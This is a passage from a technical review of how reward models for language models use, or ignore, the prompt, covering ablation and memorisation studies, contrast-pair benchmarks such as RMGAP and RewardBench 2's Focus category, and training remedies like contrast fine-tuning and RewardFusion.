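| 97 | 61.8 | 11.8 |

Dou and colleagues conclude that the model learned a shortcut and often relies mainly on the response. But they deleted text from the start of the conversation, so the user's final question remained the longest. In a long conversation, the last tenth may contain the whole question, and a human judge might also do nearly as well without the rest. Their own analysis supports this objection, since they found that the text needed to judge a response tends to be near the end. Deleting the first 90% lowered performance by 3.5 points and deleting the next 7% lowered it by another 6.6, so the model was clearly using the words near the end.

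The result at 97% is better evidence for the shortcut. Only nine words of a 300-word conversation would remain, yet the model kept more than half of its advantage over guessing. The dataset may partly explain this, since people can usually choose between an abusive response and a polite one without reading the conversation. Testing people on the same shortened conversations would show how much of the remaining accuracy is legitimate.

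Dou and colleagues also measured attention, the weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes inside the network. Most of the attention went to the special markers at the start of the input and before the response. Depending on the layer, the conversation received 5% to 22% and the response 6% to 20%. The response received less than the conversation in five of the seven groups of layers, so these figures don't show that the model favoured the response over the prompt. Attention is in any case only a rough guide to what determines a score.

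They also report that the model attended more to the conversation when it judged a pair correctly. The published values can't show this, because they add up to about 1 for both correct and incorrect judgements. They show only how attention was distributed within the conversation. In most layers, the last tenth of the conversation received more attention when the model was wrong.

In their case studies, which are closer to contrast instructions, they edited conversations by hand so that a good response no longer suited them, and the response still scored highly. In one example, its score rose from 2.87 to 2.95. But this compares scores across prompts, so a change in the prompt offset could have hidden a real loss of fit. Scoring a second response that suits the edited conversation would have shown whether it did.

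### Removing the question altogether

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* removes the whole question, which avoids the problem of leaving any of it in place. The experiments test four open reward models on mathematics problems ranging from school word problems to olympiad questions. Developers trained these models on solutions labelled correct or incorrect, not on preferences. Some of the models score a finished solution. Others score each step, and for these the researchers used the score of the last step.

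The main test is best-of-N selection. A language model writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model scores them, and the highest-scoring one counts as the answer. The researchers repeated the selection with the question removed, and again with it replaced by a question from another problem. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four datasets.

| Reward model and N | No selection | Own question | No question | Wrong question |
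|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, N = 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B, N = 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
| Llama 8B, whole solution, N = 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B, step by step, N = 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

Without the question, the reward models kept 71% to 93% of the improvement from selection. The paper infers that they score the coherence of a solution and make little use of the problem statement.

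A worked solution often reveals its question, though. If it begins "Anna has 3 apples and buys 4 more, so she has 3 + 4 = 7", a reader can work out what the problem asked and check the arithmetic. A model that selects good solutions without seeing the question may therefore still be evaluating them carefully. Preference data for chatbots may be different, since the answer "Read-Only Memory" does not reveal whether someone asked about ROM or RAM.

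The wrong-question results are evidence that the reward models don't rely on the response alone, because a scorer that did would perform equally well with a wrong question and a missing one. With the Llama models, a wrong question removed the whole benefit of selection. A perfect judge would have done about the same, because no solution to the original problem correctly answers a different one, so the judge would have to choose arbitrarily. The paper treats the drop as further evidence that reward models check consistency without understanding the problem, but for these two models it could equally indicate that they check whether the solution answers the question.

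A third change, which resembles a contrast pair, replaced the numbers in a question with random ones and kept the rest of the wording. The researchers tested it on the smaller Skywork model with 32 solutions per question. The scores changed more than they did when the question was missing or wrong, especially on the school problems. The model was therefore sensitive to small edits, at least when the edits involved numbers. It may only have been responding to the mismatch between the numbers in the question and those in the solution. The paper reports how much the scores changed, but not whether they rose or fell.

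### Splitting the gap between two responses

In *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) also replaced the prompt, but they measured the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. They used QRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model, and two of its training datasets. For each pair of responses, they computed the gap under the original prompt and again under randomly chosen prompts. The gaps under random prompts still centred on their original values.

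The same model can show this result and still give much lower scores under random prompts, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found. Two answers about renewing a passport are both off topic under a question about eggs, so both scores may fall by three points, leaving the gap between them unchanged. The scores reflect the change of topic, but the prompt has little influence on which of two on-topic answers ranks higher, and contrast pairs depend on that ranking.

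Mao and colleagues then try to measure how much of a gap comes from the responses alone. They write the score as r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y), where r₂ is the prompt-free part and r₁ is the prompt-related part. For responses y₁ and y₂, the gap splits in the same way:

Δr(x) = Δr₁(x) + Δr₂.

Averaging each response's score over many prompts can give a misleading estimate of r₂. In an extreme example from Mao and colleagues, y₁ scores a million under 0.1% of prompts and 0 under the rest, while y₂ scores 0 under that 0.1% and 1 under the rest. y₁ averages 1,000 and y₂ averages 0.999, although y₂ scores higher under 99.9% of prompts. Scores from different prompts also have different offsets, so their averages may not be comparable.

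They therefore average preference probabilities. The prompt-free gap is the number Δr₂ for which

average over prompts of σ( Δr(x) − Δr₂ ) = ½.

Once this number is subtracted, the remaining preferences favour neither response overall. The RAM and ROM scores from the four-part split show how the calculation works. The gap between "Random Access Memory" and "Read-Only Memory" was 1.0 under the RAM question and −0.2 under the ROM question. Let both prompts count equally:

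1. Try Δr₂ = 0. The two probabilities are σ(1.0) = 0.73 and σ(−0.2) = 0.45, and their average is 0.59. This is above ½, so Δr₂ must be larger.
2. Try Δr₂ = 1. The average of σ(0) and σ(−1.2) is 0.37, so Δr₂ must be smaller.
3. Try 0.5, halfway between. The average is 0.48, so Δr₂ must be slightly smaller.
4. Keep halving the interval. The search ends at 0.4.

The prompt-free gap is 0.4, and the prompt-related gap is +0.6 under the RAM question and −0.6 under the ROM question. The result agrees with the four-part split when there are two equally weighted prompts, but it can differ from a simple average when there are more. For example, gaps of 10, 0 and 0 average 3.3, but the balancing method gives about 1.1, because a huge gap counts for no more than a near-certain preference.

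The term "information-theoretic" in the title refers to the method's justification, which uses mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Mao and colleagues require the prompt-related preference to have no mutual information with the preference averaged over prompts, and the prompt-free preference to contain no information about the particular prompt. A useless split could meet both conditions by making each part always favour the same response, so they also maximise the uncertainty in the prompt-related preference. They prove that the balancing method gives an optimal solution.

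One weakness is that the result depends on the choice of weights. In principle, each prompt should count in proportion to how likely it is to have produced the two responses. When this is unknown, Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among the others. If the RAM question had a weight of 80% instead of 50%, the prompt-free gap in the example would rise from 0.4 to about 0.77 with the same scores. At 100%, the whole gap would count as prompt-free. The prompt-free gap is useful for comparing pairs under one set of weights, but it isn't a fixed property of a reward model.

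Mao and colleagues also acknowledge that the additive form may not suit every reward model. They tried the method on artificial scores in which length multiplied the prompt-related part. The estimates were inexact, but most pairs with a longer rejected response still had smaller prompt-free gaps, as they should.

### Two toy datasets

Mao and colleagues tested whether the split detects a known shortcut, a bias towards longer responses, and found that it does. They built a dataset from SHP, a public collection of preferences between Reddit comments, so that the preferred response was longer in 80% of pairs. They then trained a reward model with 1 billion parameters on it. During training, the prompt-free gap grew quickly for pairs with a longer preferred response and fell for the other pairs, which means that the model increasingly favoured the longer response in both groups. The prompt-related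 gap grew more slowly.

Researchers built another dataset to test whether a model would use an obvious instruction in the prompt. They copied some of the response pairs, reversed the preference in each copy, and added a sentence to its prompt asking for a response "as long as possible" or "as short as possible", whichever justified the reversal. The same two responses then had opposite labels, so only the prompt could explain which was better. A model could get the added pairs right by reading that sentence and comparing lengths. But after ordinary training, the prompt-free part of the score still dominated the gaps between responses, and it strongly favoured the responses that people had originally rejected.

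The added pairs also lowered the model's average on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, from 52.0% to 46.4%. This benchmark compares two responses at a time, so guessing gives 50%, and both models scored close to that. The gaps measured during training are more informative. They show that including pairs whose labels depend on the prompt does not guarantee that a small model will learn from the prompt.

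### Predicting a score before there is a response

A memorised prompt pattern would make scores partly predictable from the prompt. Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026), in *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, found that scores are often predictable in this way. They used 4,000 prompts, split equally among general chat, instruction following, mathematics and coding. Five chatbots each wrote 32 responses to every prompt, and three reward models scored them. For each prompt, chatbot and reward model, the researchers averaged the 32 scores. They used half of the prompts to fit a linear formula that predicted this average from an embedding of the prompt, and tested it on the other half.

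The table gives the range of R² across the five chatbots. R² is the share of the variation in average scores that the formula explains. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the formula does no better than always guessing the mean, and a negative value means it does worse.

| Prompts | OpenAssistant-RM | GRM-2B-RM | InternLM-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.46 to 0.59 | 0.29 to 0.45 | 0.22 to 0.44 |
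| Coding | 0.26 to 0.50 | 0.51 to 0.61 | 0.17 to 0.36 |
| Mathematics | 0.19 to 0.34 | −0.21 to 0.18 | 0.02 to 0.12 |
| Instruction following | 0.23 to 0.27 | 0.09 to 0.19 | −0.14 to 0.06 |
| General chat | 0.39 to 0.49 | 0.24 to 0.30 | 0.15 to 0.25 |

The formula worked within some categories, so it did more than distinguish code from chat. For InternLM-RM, though, it explained almost nothing within the mathematics or instruction-following categories.

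The ranking loss does not constrain the prompt offset, so the offset could have been arbitrary and impossible to predict. Hasanaliyev and colleagues speculate that a reward model may learn one common scale because its training data contain many prompts with only a few responses each. They also speculate that training may have taught the model to give refusals low scores whatever the prompt.

Neither idea requires the model to have memorised anything about particular prompts, and there is a simpler explanation. Chatbots give worse answers to harder questions, and a good reward model should give those answers lower scores, so anyone who can recognise a hard question can predict a low average. The average also depends on the chatbot's strengths. One that writes good Python and poor poetry should score higher on prompts that ask for Python.

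Two results from Hasanaliyev and colleagues support this explanation. Using the predictions to choose a chatbot for each prompt gave better combinations of reward and computing cost than always using one chatbot. The prompt offset is the same for every chatbot and cannot help with this choice, so the predictions must also have captured differences in how well the chatbots answered, at least as the reward models judged it. The method also worked on 12,000 multiple-choice questions where the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. These rewards came from an answer key, so there was no reward model that could have memorised anything.

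Even a response-only shortcut can make scores predictable from the prompt. If a reward model gives long answers higher scores, responses to a request for an essay will score higher on average than responses to a request for a synonym. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found evidence of this kind of effect when they replaced every prompt with one fixed, generic instruction and rescored the original responses. Scores still clustered by original prompt for every model they tested, although the models no longer received that prompt. The clusters must have come from the responses, which tend to resemble each other when they answer the same question.

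But the real prompts did help the scores match human ratings. On HelpSteer, the correlation between a prompt's average score and its average human rating was 0.40 to 0.58 with the real prompts and fell to between −0.03 and 0.15 with the generic instruction. Predictable scores can therefore come from real difficulty, chatbot skill, response style or memorised patterns, and the R² values cannot separate these causes.

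### Direct studies of memorisation

To show that a reward model has memorised an example, researchers need to know how the model would have behaved without it. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained the same 1-billion-parameter model on 25 overlapping subsets of a preference dataset, so that each pair was in 20 subsets and left out of five. A pair's counterfactual memorisation is the average probability of ranking it correctly when it is in the training data, minus the average when it is not. For example, averages of 0.9 and 0.6 give a value of 0.3.

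They did this for two datasets, PRISM, with about 58,000 pairs, and Community, with about 137,000. In both, people had chatted with language models and rated the responses. The models were likely to rank most pairs correctly even without training on them, and they rarely memorised pairs strongly. The pairs they did strongly memorise were often exceptions to a simple rule. In unfamiliar pairs, the models tended to rank the longer response higher, and when people preferred the shorter one, the models mostly ranked the pair correctly only after training on it. The models also favoured responses that complied with a request, and had to memorise pairs where people preferred a refusal.

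A reward model can therefore both use a shortcut for new pairs and memorise some of the training pairs for which the shortcut fails. Good accuracy on the training data would then hide the shortcut.

The models also learned patterns that came from how the datasets were made. In PRISM, where the responses came from 21 chatbots, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which chatbots had written the two responses. In Community, the user's education level was one predictor, but nearly all the users in the relevant education group came from a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues think the models had picked up on that round through its users' prompts and preferences, which is the closest their results come to showing a memorised prompt pattern.

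They also argue that reward models memorise the wrong pairs, because memorisation was strongest where people had a clear preference and it should have been unnecessary. The training objective for PRISM used the size of the preference, which may have contributed to this effect, but the effect also appeared in Community, where the model did not receive that information directly.

The study measures whether training on a pair helps the model with that same pair, not whether a memorised preference carries over to a similar prompt that needs a different answer. Its estimates are also noisy because each pair has only five held-out runs.

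*Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on a language model, describes a "catastrophic collapse in performance" when a reward model was trained on the same data a second time, which the developers attribute to memorisation. They instead trained in two stages, with one pass over about 4 million lower-quality examples followed by about 350,000 better ones. The report gives no figures for the collapse and does not specify whether the model had memorised prompts, responses or whole pairs.

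### A proposed test for memorised prompts

No published study appears to have tested whether memorised prompts cause reward models to fail contrast pairs. A study could test this by comparing contrast pairs in which the model was trained on one of the prompts with similar pairs in which it was trained on neither.

A researcher would build the contrast pairs before training and remove those with interchangeable answers. Prompt B and its responses would always stay out of the training data. Prompt A would go into the training data for a random half of the pairs, with its preferred response y_A and a rejected response, and stay out for the other half. Random assignment would make the two halves alike in similarity, length and topic. The researcher would also have to remove other near-duplicates of A and B from the training data, or the model would in effect have seen the held-out prompts. Shen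 and colleagues took their pairs from held-out data, but a held-out prompt can still closely resemble a training prompt.

After training, the reward model would score y_A and y_B under prompt B, where y_B is the right answer. If a memorised pattern carries over from prompt A, y_A will outscore y_B more often in the half where the model trained on prompt A. The researcher would also compare the two responses under an unrelated prompt, because the model might have learned to give y_A a high score under any prompt. Each comparison uses a single prompt, so the prompt offset cancels.

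| Where training on prompt A helps y_A against y_B | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Under prompt A only | The model remembers the example without carrying it over |
| Under prompts A and B, but not the unrelated prompt | Memorised prompt pattern |
| Under all three prompts | Memorised response |
| Under none of them | No sign that the model memorised the example |

Suppose y_B beats y_A under prompt B in 55% of pairs when the model had not trained on prompt A, but in only 45% when it had. If training on prompt A does not change the result under the unrelated prompt, the ten-point drop is evidence of a memorised prompt pattern. With 1,000 independent pairs in each half, the standard error of the difference is about 2.2 points, so a drop this large would be hard to attribute to chance. Training a second model with the halves swapped would let each pair serve as its own control, much as in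 Verhoeven and colleagues' design.

If the two halves gave the same low score, memorising individual prompts would be an unlikely cause. The model could still have learned a broad pattern from thousands of prompts, and removing a few near-duplicates would not change that. The underlying language model may also have been trained on the test questions before reward training began, especially if they came from public websites such as StackExchange.

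A researcher who knows an existing reward model's training data could match seen and unseen prompts by similarity, length and topic. This would avoid retraining, but the comparison would be weaker. Developers don't choose training prompts at random, so the two groups might differ in ways that the matching missed.

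## Later tests in which a change of prompt must change the preference

Shen and colleagues searched existing data for similar prompts that might need different answers. Several later benchmarks start from a fixed set of responses and use a language model to write prompts that change which response is best. Because each prompt is written to favor a particular response, there is no need to infer the correct preference from a similarity score.

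### Preference reversals

Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) give an early example in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*. They point out that many preferences hold only in certain circumstances. For example, the best answer to a medical question may depend on whether the person asking is a doctor. When a prompt leaves this out, annotators have to guess, which may help explain why they sometimes agree on only about 65% of pairs.

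Their dataset contains more than 20,000 judgments. Every judgment has a counterpart with the same prompt and responses but a different context, which makes the other response better. One pair uses a prompt for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The essay should give verified nutritional facts and historical data under one context, and cover the economic impact on the food industry under the other. An essay about vitamins should win under the first context and an essay about restaurant sales under the second.

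Pitis and colleagues generated the data with GPT-4 Turbo, using instructions designed to produce labels that people would agree with. They acknowledge that this made the right choice rather easy for anyone who reads the context.

They also work out how a missing context adds to a reward model's error. Let c be the context the user has in mind and ĉ the context the model assumes. Let Δ be the true difference in value between the two responses, and Δ̂ the model's estimate of it. Then

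|Δ_c − Δ̂_ĉ| ≤ |Δ_c − Δ̂_c| + |Δ̂_c − Δ̂_ĉ|.

The first term on the right is the error that remains when the model has the right context. The second is the change in its estimate when it assumes a different one. Suppose the true difference is 2, and the model estimates 1.5 with the right context but −1 with the wrong one. The total error is 3, of which 0.5 would remain with the right context and 2.5 comes from assuming the wrong one. A reversal dataset states the context, so it measures only the first kind of error.

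Pitis and colleagues found that existing models did better with the context than without it, but sometimes failed to use it fully. Specific criteria helped more than descriptions of a situation, which helped more than a general profile of the user.

### Four styles and a prompt for each

*RMGAP*, a benchmark from May 2026, extends the idea to four responses. It has 1,097 items: 397 for chat, 253 for writing, 225 for reasoning and 222 for safety. The researchers built each item in five steps:

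1. Take a question from an existing dataset.
2. Choose four style profiles. Each profile sets a level from 1 to 5 for formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. The levels of any two profiles must differ by at least 8 in total, out of a possible 20.
3. Have language models answer the question in each of the four styles.
4. Show all four responses to a language model. For each one, ask the model to write a realistic request that only this response fits, without using style labels such as "formal" or "concise".
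5. Have a language model paraphrase each request twice.

An item therefore has four responses and twelve prompts. The table summarises an item whose original question is a request for a definition of armed robbery.

| Response | Style | Request written to suit it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highly formal, terse, semi-technical, strictly objective, loosely organised | A precise, objective definition for legal documents in a criminal case |
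| 2 | Casual, verbose, in lay terms, highly subjective, rigorously organised | A conversational explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop |
| 3 | Informal, moderately long, in lay terms, subjective, fragmented | Just the basics, without legal jargon, for someone new to the term |
| 4 | Highly formal, verbose, in lay terms, balanced, rigorously organised | A detailed legal analysis of the crime, offenders' methods and the reasons for severe penalties |

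All four responses describe the same crime, so a reward model cannot rank them by topic. It should score response 1 highest when the user is preparing legal documents and response 2 highest when the user is preparing for the workshop.

Each prompt allows three comparisons between the intended response and the others. Pairwise accuracy is the share of these comparisons that the reward model gets right, and guessing gives 50%. Best-of-four accuracy counts a prompt as correct only if the intended response beats all three others, so guessing gives 25%. Ranking consistency is the share of requests for which the reward model ranks all four responses in the same order under the original wording and both paraphrases. There are 24 possible orders, so random rankings would agree about 0.17% of the time, or (1/24)². None of the three measures depends on the prompt offset.

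Suppose a response-only scorer always ranks response 4 first, then 2, 3 and 1. It gets all three comparisons right when response 4 is the right one for the prompt, two when it is response 2, one when it is response 3 and none when it is response 1. That is six out of twelve, or 50%, and any other fixed order gives the same total. Its best-of-four accuracy is 25%. But its ranking consistency is 100%, so this measure means little unless the accuracy is also well above chance.

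### Doubts about the labels

The armed robbery example does not fully follow the benchmark's rules. The profiles of responses 2 and 4 differ by a total of six levels, four in formality and two in objectivity, instead of the required eight. The first request also uses the word "objective", which is one of the style labels.

One of the labels is debatable too. Response 4 lists the elements of the crime: a weapon or threats of violence, the intent to rob and the taking of property. A lawyer who wanted a precise definition might well prefer it to the shorter response 1.

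Two language models reviewed the items, and a third settled their disagreements. They rated each request for quality, for how strongly it favoured its intended response, and for how well it matched that response's content. An item passed if each rating averaged at least 7 out of 10 across its four requests, so one request rated 1 could pass alongside three rated 9. The researchers inspected a random 20% of the items themselves but did not measure how often people pick the intended response, so it is unclear how close to 100% a perfect judge would score. Shen and colleagues did check their retrieved pairs with human judges.

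The two methods also test different things. Retrieval produces pairs in which the swapped answer is often factually wrong, as with RAM and ROM. In the newer benchmark, all four responses should be correct, and the researchers used programs to check this for mathematics and code. A reward model that scores low on this benchmark therefore neglects the requested style or audience, but it could still be good at noticing when a response answers the wrong question.

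### What current reward models score

The researchers tested 24 scorers, some of which use the same language model in different ways. The table gives a selection, in per cent.

| Scorer | Pairwise accuracy | Best-of-four accuracy | Ranking consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a reward model | 70.0 | 49.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four responses | 69.8 | 49.3 | 16.3 |
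| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four responses | 67.8 | 46.8 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, judging whether each response is good | 66.8 | 43.8 | 34.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, rating each response from 1 to 10 | 52.5 | 29.2 | 42.3 |
| Median of all 24 | 60.6 | 37.0 | 46.9 |
| Random scores | 50 | 25 | 0.2 |

The first model in the table clearly used the prompt in Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's tests, but here it picks the intended response less than half the time. It can evidently detect when a response belongs to another conversation, but it often fails to identify which of four on-topic responses suits the user.

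Most of the fall from 70% to 49% comes from the lower chance level, which is 50% with two responses and 25% with four, though *RMGAP* presents the fall as evidence that choosing the best of several responses is much harder than comparing two. As a share of the gap between chance and a perfect score, the model's improvement over guessing is 40% on pairs and 32% with four responses.

Larger models did not do much better. A reward model with 8 billion parameters matched a chatbot with 235 billion, and the reward model's rankings varied far less when the wording changed.

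Two of the scorers are language models trained with direct preference optimization, the method of Rafailov and colleagues, so a reward can be calculated from the probabilities they give to a response. With this reward, their pairwise accuracy was only about 55%, but their ranking consistency was 56% to 59%, close to that of the best reward model. One would expect a scorer that relies mainly on the response to produce such rankings, which are fairly stable and depend little on the requested style.

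RM-Mistral-7B also had chance accuracy, 50% on pairs and 25% with four responses, but its ranking consistency was just 0.6%. A fixed preference would have given the same order every time, so its rankings must be close to random. This is odd for a trained reward model and could mean that something went wrong when the researchers ran it.

Some chatbot judges did worse than chance. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which rated each response from 1 to 10, had a pairwise accuracy of 30.0% and a best-of-four accuracy of 9.6%. This is probably because the benchmark counts ties between whole-number ratings as errors. A judge that tied in 40% of comparisons and guessed in the rest would score 30%. RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, is more lenient and gives a judge half a point when two responses tie for the top rating and one of them is correct.

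### When a criterion conflicts with the default preference

A reward model may follow a request easily when it already favours the right response. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) separates these cases from the harder ones. Its benchmark has 3,725 pairs of responses across text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Annotators wrote a criterion for each pair and chose the response that met it better.

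The researchers first asked each model for its preference without the criterion. They then split the pairs by whether this default preference matched the annotators' label, and tested the model again with the criterion. Accuracy was lower on pairs where the default conflicted with the label, by 26.32% for GPT-4o-mini and 18.50% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The paper does not specify whether these falls are relative or in percentage points. If GPT-4o-mini had been right on 85% of the agreeing pairs, a fall of 26.32 points would reduce its accuracy to 58.7%, while a relative fall of 26.32% would reduce it to 62.6%.

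If these figures are percentage points, we can interpret them with a simple model. Suppose a judge ignores the criterion and repeats its default in a share s of cases, and has an accuracy of a in the rest. On agreeing pairs the default is right, so the judge's accuracy is s + (1 − s)a, while on conflicting pairs it is (1 − s)a. The difference is s, so GPT-4o-mini would be ignoring the criterion in about 26% of cases.

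That figure is probably too high, because the conflicting group also contains pairs that are hard to judge. If a model misjudges a blurry image, it may choose the wrong response both with and without the criterion. The comparison between the two models is also imprecise, since each model's defaults determine which pairs go into which group.

Xiong, Ge and colleagues (2025) avoided that problem in *Multi-Crit* by using only human labels. They asked chatbots to judge pairs of responses to questions about images, applying one criterion at a time, such as creativity or factual accuracy. In 206 of 299 open-ended tasks and 109 of 126 reasoning tasks, people preferred different responses under different criteria. The strongest chatbots got every criterion right in 32.78% of the open-ended tasks and 53.17% of the reasoning tasks.

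A judge that always chose the same response regardless of the criterion would fail every task with a conflict. Even if it were right on all the others, it could reach only 31% on the open-ended tasks and 13% on the reasoning tasks. The best result is barely above this limit on the open-ended tasks and well above it on the reasoning tasks.

### Off-target answers in RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 has a category called Focus, which tests whether a reward model can recognise a good, on-topic answer. Each of its 495 prompts comes with one suitable response and three off-target ones. Malik and colleagues made the off-target responses by having a language model rewrite the user's prompt into a slightly different request, which chatbots then answered.

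In one example, the user asks about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945. The three off-target responses discuss the effects on international relations, the long-term environmental impact and changes in American public opinion. Each would be a sensible answer to a different question about the same event. The researchers checked the method by hand, but not every item.

Current reward models do very well on Focus. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 98.4%. The Qwen3-8B version scored 96.4%, almost twice its best-of-four accuracy on *RMGAP*, which has the same chance level. Answers to a different question are probably easier to reject than correct answers in an unsuitable style, though debatable labels in *RMGAP* may account for some of the gap. Two general chatbots used as judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, scored lower on Focus, at 80.5% and 86.2%.

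Training data made a large difference to scores on Focus. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from the same language model on two public preference collections. The best model trained on one scored 71.3%, and the best trained on the other scored 93.7%.

### Which tests a response-only scorer could pass

A test can rule out the response-only shortcut only if the response that wins under one prompt loses under another. The table gives the percentage scores that a scorer using this shortcut could get.

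| Test | Response-only score |
|---|---|
| Preference reversals (Pitis and colleagues) | 50 |
| Four styles (*RMGAP*), pairwise accuracy | 50 |
| Four styles, best-of-four accuracy | 25 |
| All criteria right (Xiong and colleagues), open-ended tasks | 0 to 31 |
| All criteria right, reasoning tasks | 0 to 13 |
| Criterion against default (Jin and colleagues) | 100 where they agree, 0 where they conflict |
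| Focus (Malik and colleagues) | 0 to 100 |

Focus is the weak point because its off-target responses are wrong every time they appear. A scorer could pass without using the prompt if these responses had something in common, such as a narrower subject or a different kind of opening sentence. We cannot tell from the high scores whether this happened. Researchers could remove the doubt and turn Focus into a contrast set by also scoring the same four responses under the rewritten prompts, since each off-target response is the right answer to one of them.

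*Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow individual users' preferences, checks directly for superficial cues. It trains simple classifiers to separate preferred from rejected responses by style alone. It also has a language model reword every response, to see whether reward models still prefer the same ones. The paper concludes that these cues do not explain its results.

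### Reward models that write out their reasoning

Some newer reward models write a critique before they give a verdict. So far there is only weak evidence that this helps them use the prompt, although it might, since a critique can restate what the user asked for and compare each response with it.

Jin and colleagues compared how well chatbots judged when they answered immediately and when they wrote a critique first. Writing a critique helped weaker models but made little or no difference to stronger ones, and sometimes slightly lowered their accuracy. These results cover the whole benchmark, so they do not show whether critiques help on the conflicting pairs.

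The same researchers also trained two reward models. On pairs without ties, the one that gives only a score reached 73.7% and the one that explains its choice reached 69.7%. The comparison is not a fair test of reasoning, because the two started from different language models and the one that explains its choice trained on only 10,000 examples, about 3% of the data.

Xiong and colleagues report that models with additional training in reasoning were no better at judging the reasoning tasks and became worse at recognising when two criteria favour different responses.

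*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a critique-writing model without human labels. It rewards verdicts that agree with the model's other verdicts on the same pair, from both current and earlier rounds of training, and gives a smaller reward to critiques that resemble the model's other critiques. With Qwen3-8B, the average over five preference benchmarks rose from 70.9% to 73.5%.

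None of the five benchmarks requires the preference to change with the prompt, and the training method does not encourage this either. A judge that always preferred the longer response would give consistent verdicts and receive the full reward for them.

The style benchmark could test this more directly, but its chatbot judges had to reply with only a number, a ranking, or "yes" or "no". Rerunning the same judges and allowing them to write a critique would show whether this helps them choose the response that suits the request.

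## Training reward models to use the prompt, and the effect on the chatbot

The most direct way to improve a reward model's low score on contrast instructions is to train it on more contrast pairs. Shen and colleagues built such pairs from the training split of each dataset and added them to the ordinary training data. This contrast fine-tuning raised average response consistency from 53.6% to 64.2% and instruction consistency from 49.4% to 62.9%. Ordinary preference accuracy rose by only one point, to 76.6%.

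The ranking loss explains why such training should help. Suppose a reward model scores y_A higher than y_B by the same amount g under every prompt. In a contrast pair, y_A should win under one prompt and lose under the other, so the two losses add up to

−log σ(g) − log σ(−g).

This sum is lowest at g = 0, where it is about 1.39, and a fixed preference of 2 in either direction raises it to about 2.25. A model that gives the right response a margin of 2 under both prompts has a total loss of 0.25. The loss can fall below 1.39 only if the score depends on the combination of prompt and response. The calculation assumes that training includes both response comparisons from each pair, but Shen and colleagues do not specify which comparisons they used.

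### Practising on the test's own format

The improvement is weak evidence that the model makes better use of prompts in general, and Shen and colleagues themselves describe the gains as "unfair". The training and test pairs came from the same datasets and procedure, so the model could learn any cue that works on such pairs. One possible cue is the number of words a response shares with its prompt. Counting them helps little in ordinary training, where both responses address the same prompt, but in contrast pairs the right response usually shares more words. A model that learned to count shared words would do better on the test but could still prefer a wrong answer that repeated the user's question.

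It would have been fairer to train on contrast pairs from three of the datasets and test on the fourth, or to test on pairs that an expert had edited by hand.

Even after training on contrast pairs, the model closed only 36% of the gap with people working without tools on response consistency, and 42% on instruction consistency. On RealSumm it still chose the wrong summary in 39% of pairs, although the printed example could be solved by matching names. More training might have closed the rest of the gap, but we can't tell, because the paper does not report how many contrast pairs the models trained on.

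### Synonyms and averaged scores

Shen and colleagues also wanted remedies that did not copy the test. Their first, ConvexDA, changes the training data. For each preference pair, a program makes five altered versions by replacing words in the responses with synonyms. It then embeds the versions with SimCSE, reduces the vectors to two dimensions, and picks a version at a corner of the smallest convex shape that encloses the points. That version replaces the original, so the amount of training data stays the same.

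RewardFusion changes how the finished model is used. It retrieves training examples whose cosine similarity to the prompt and response is above 0.95, and averages their scores with the original score, weighted by similarity. If a response scores 1.0 and two retrieved examples with a similarity of 0.96 score 1.4 and 1.8, the new score is

(1.0 + 0.96 × 1.4 + 0.96 × 1.8) / (1 + 0.96 + 0.96) ≈ 1.39.

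The table gives averages over the four datasets for the LLaMA-7B reward models, in per cent.

| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Response consistency | Instruction consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.6 | 53.6 | 49.4 |
| RewardFusion | 75.9 | 55.6 | 53.2 |
| ConvexDA | 76.1 | 56.5 | 53.7 |
| Both | 76.2 | 57.3 | 54.1 |
| Contrast fine-tuning | 76.6 | 64.2 | 62.9 |

Neither method adds a new incentive for the model to use the prompt. ConvexDA rewords two responses to the same prompt, and RewardFusion smooths out the scores. They could still help if some of the original errors were noise. The gains were small but appeared on all four datasets. Outside the test, the Spearman correlation between the model's scores and human quality ratings also rose with both methods, from 0.46 to 0.60 on one dataset and from 0.36 to 0.42 on another.

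Too much smoothing lowers response consistency. On what appear to be the WMT pairs, consistency was 56.4% without retrieval, 58.4% with a threshold of 0.95, and 52.2% with a threshold of 0.75. At 0.75, RewardFusion averages over examples that differ from each other about as much as the two halves of a contrast pair do, which blurs the difference the test measures.

Shen and colleagues present both methods as adding no training overhead, but in their own measurements, training with ConvexDA took 1.8 times as long as training without altered versions. Using all five versions instead of one took 1.89 times as long and worked equally well.

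### Adding responses to other prompts

In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) add comparisons that ordinary training lacks. They point out that if the better response is always the longer one, pairs of responses to the same prompt cannot show whether annotators preferred it for its length or for how well it fit the prompt.

For each training example, their method draws two other examples at random and borrows their responses. It then labels the new comparisons by two rules:

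- If one response belongs to the prompt and the other is borrowed, the one that belongs wins, even if annotators had rejected it in its original pair.
- If both responses are borrowed, they tie.

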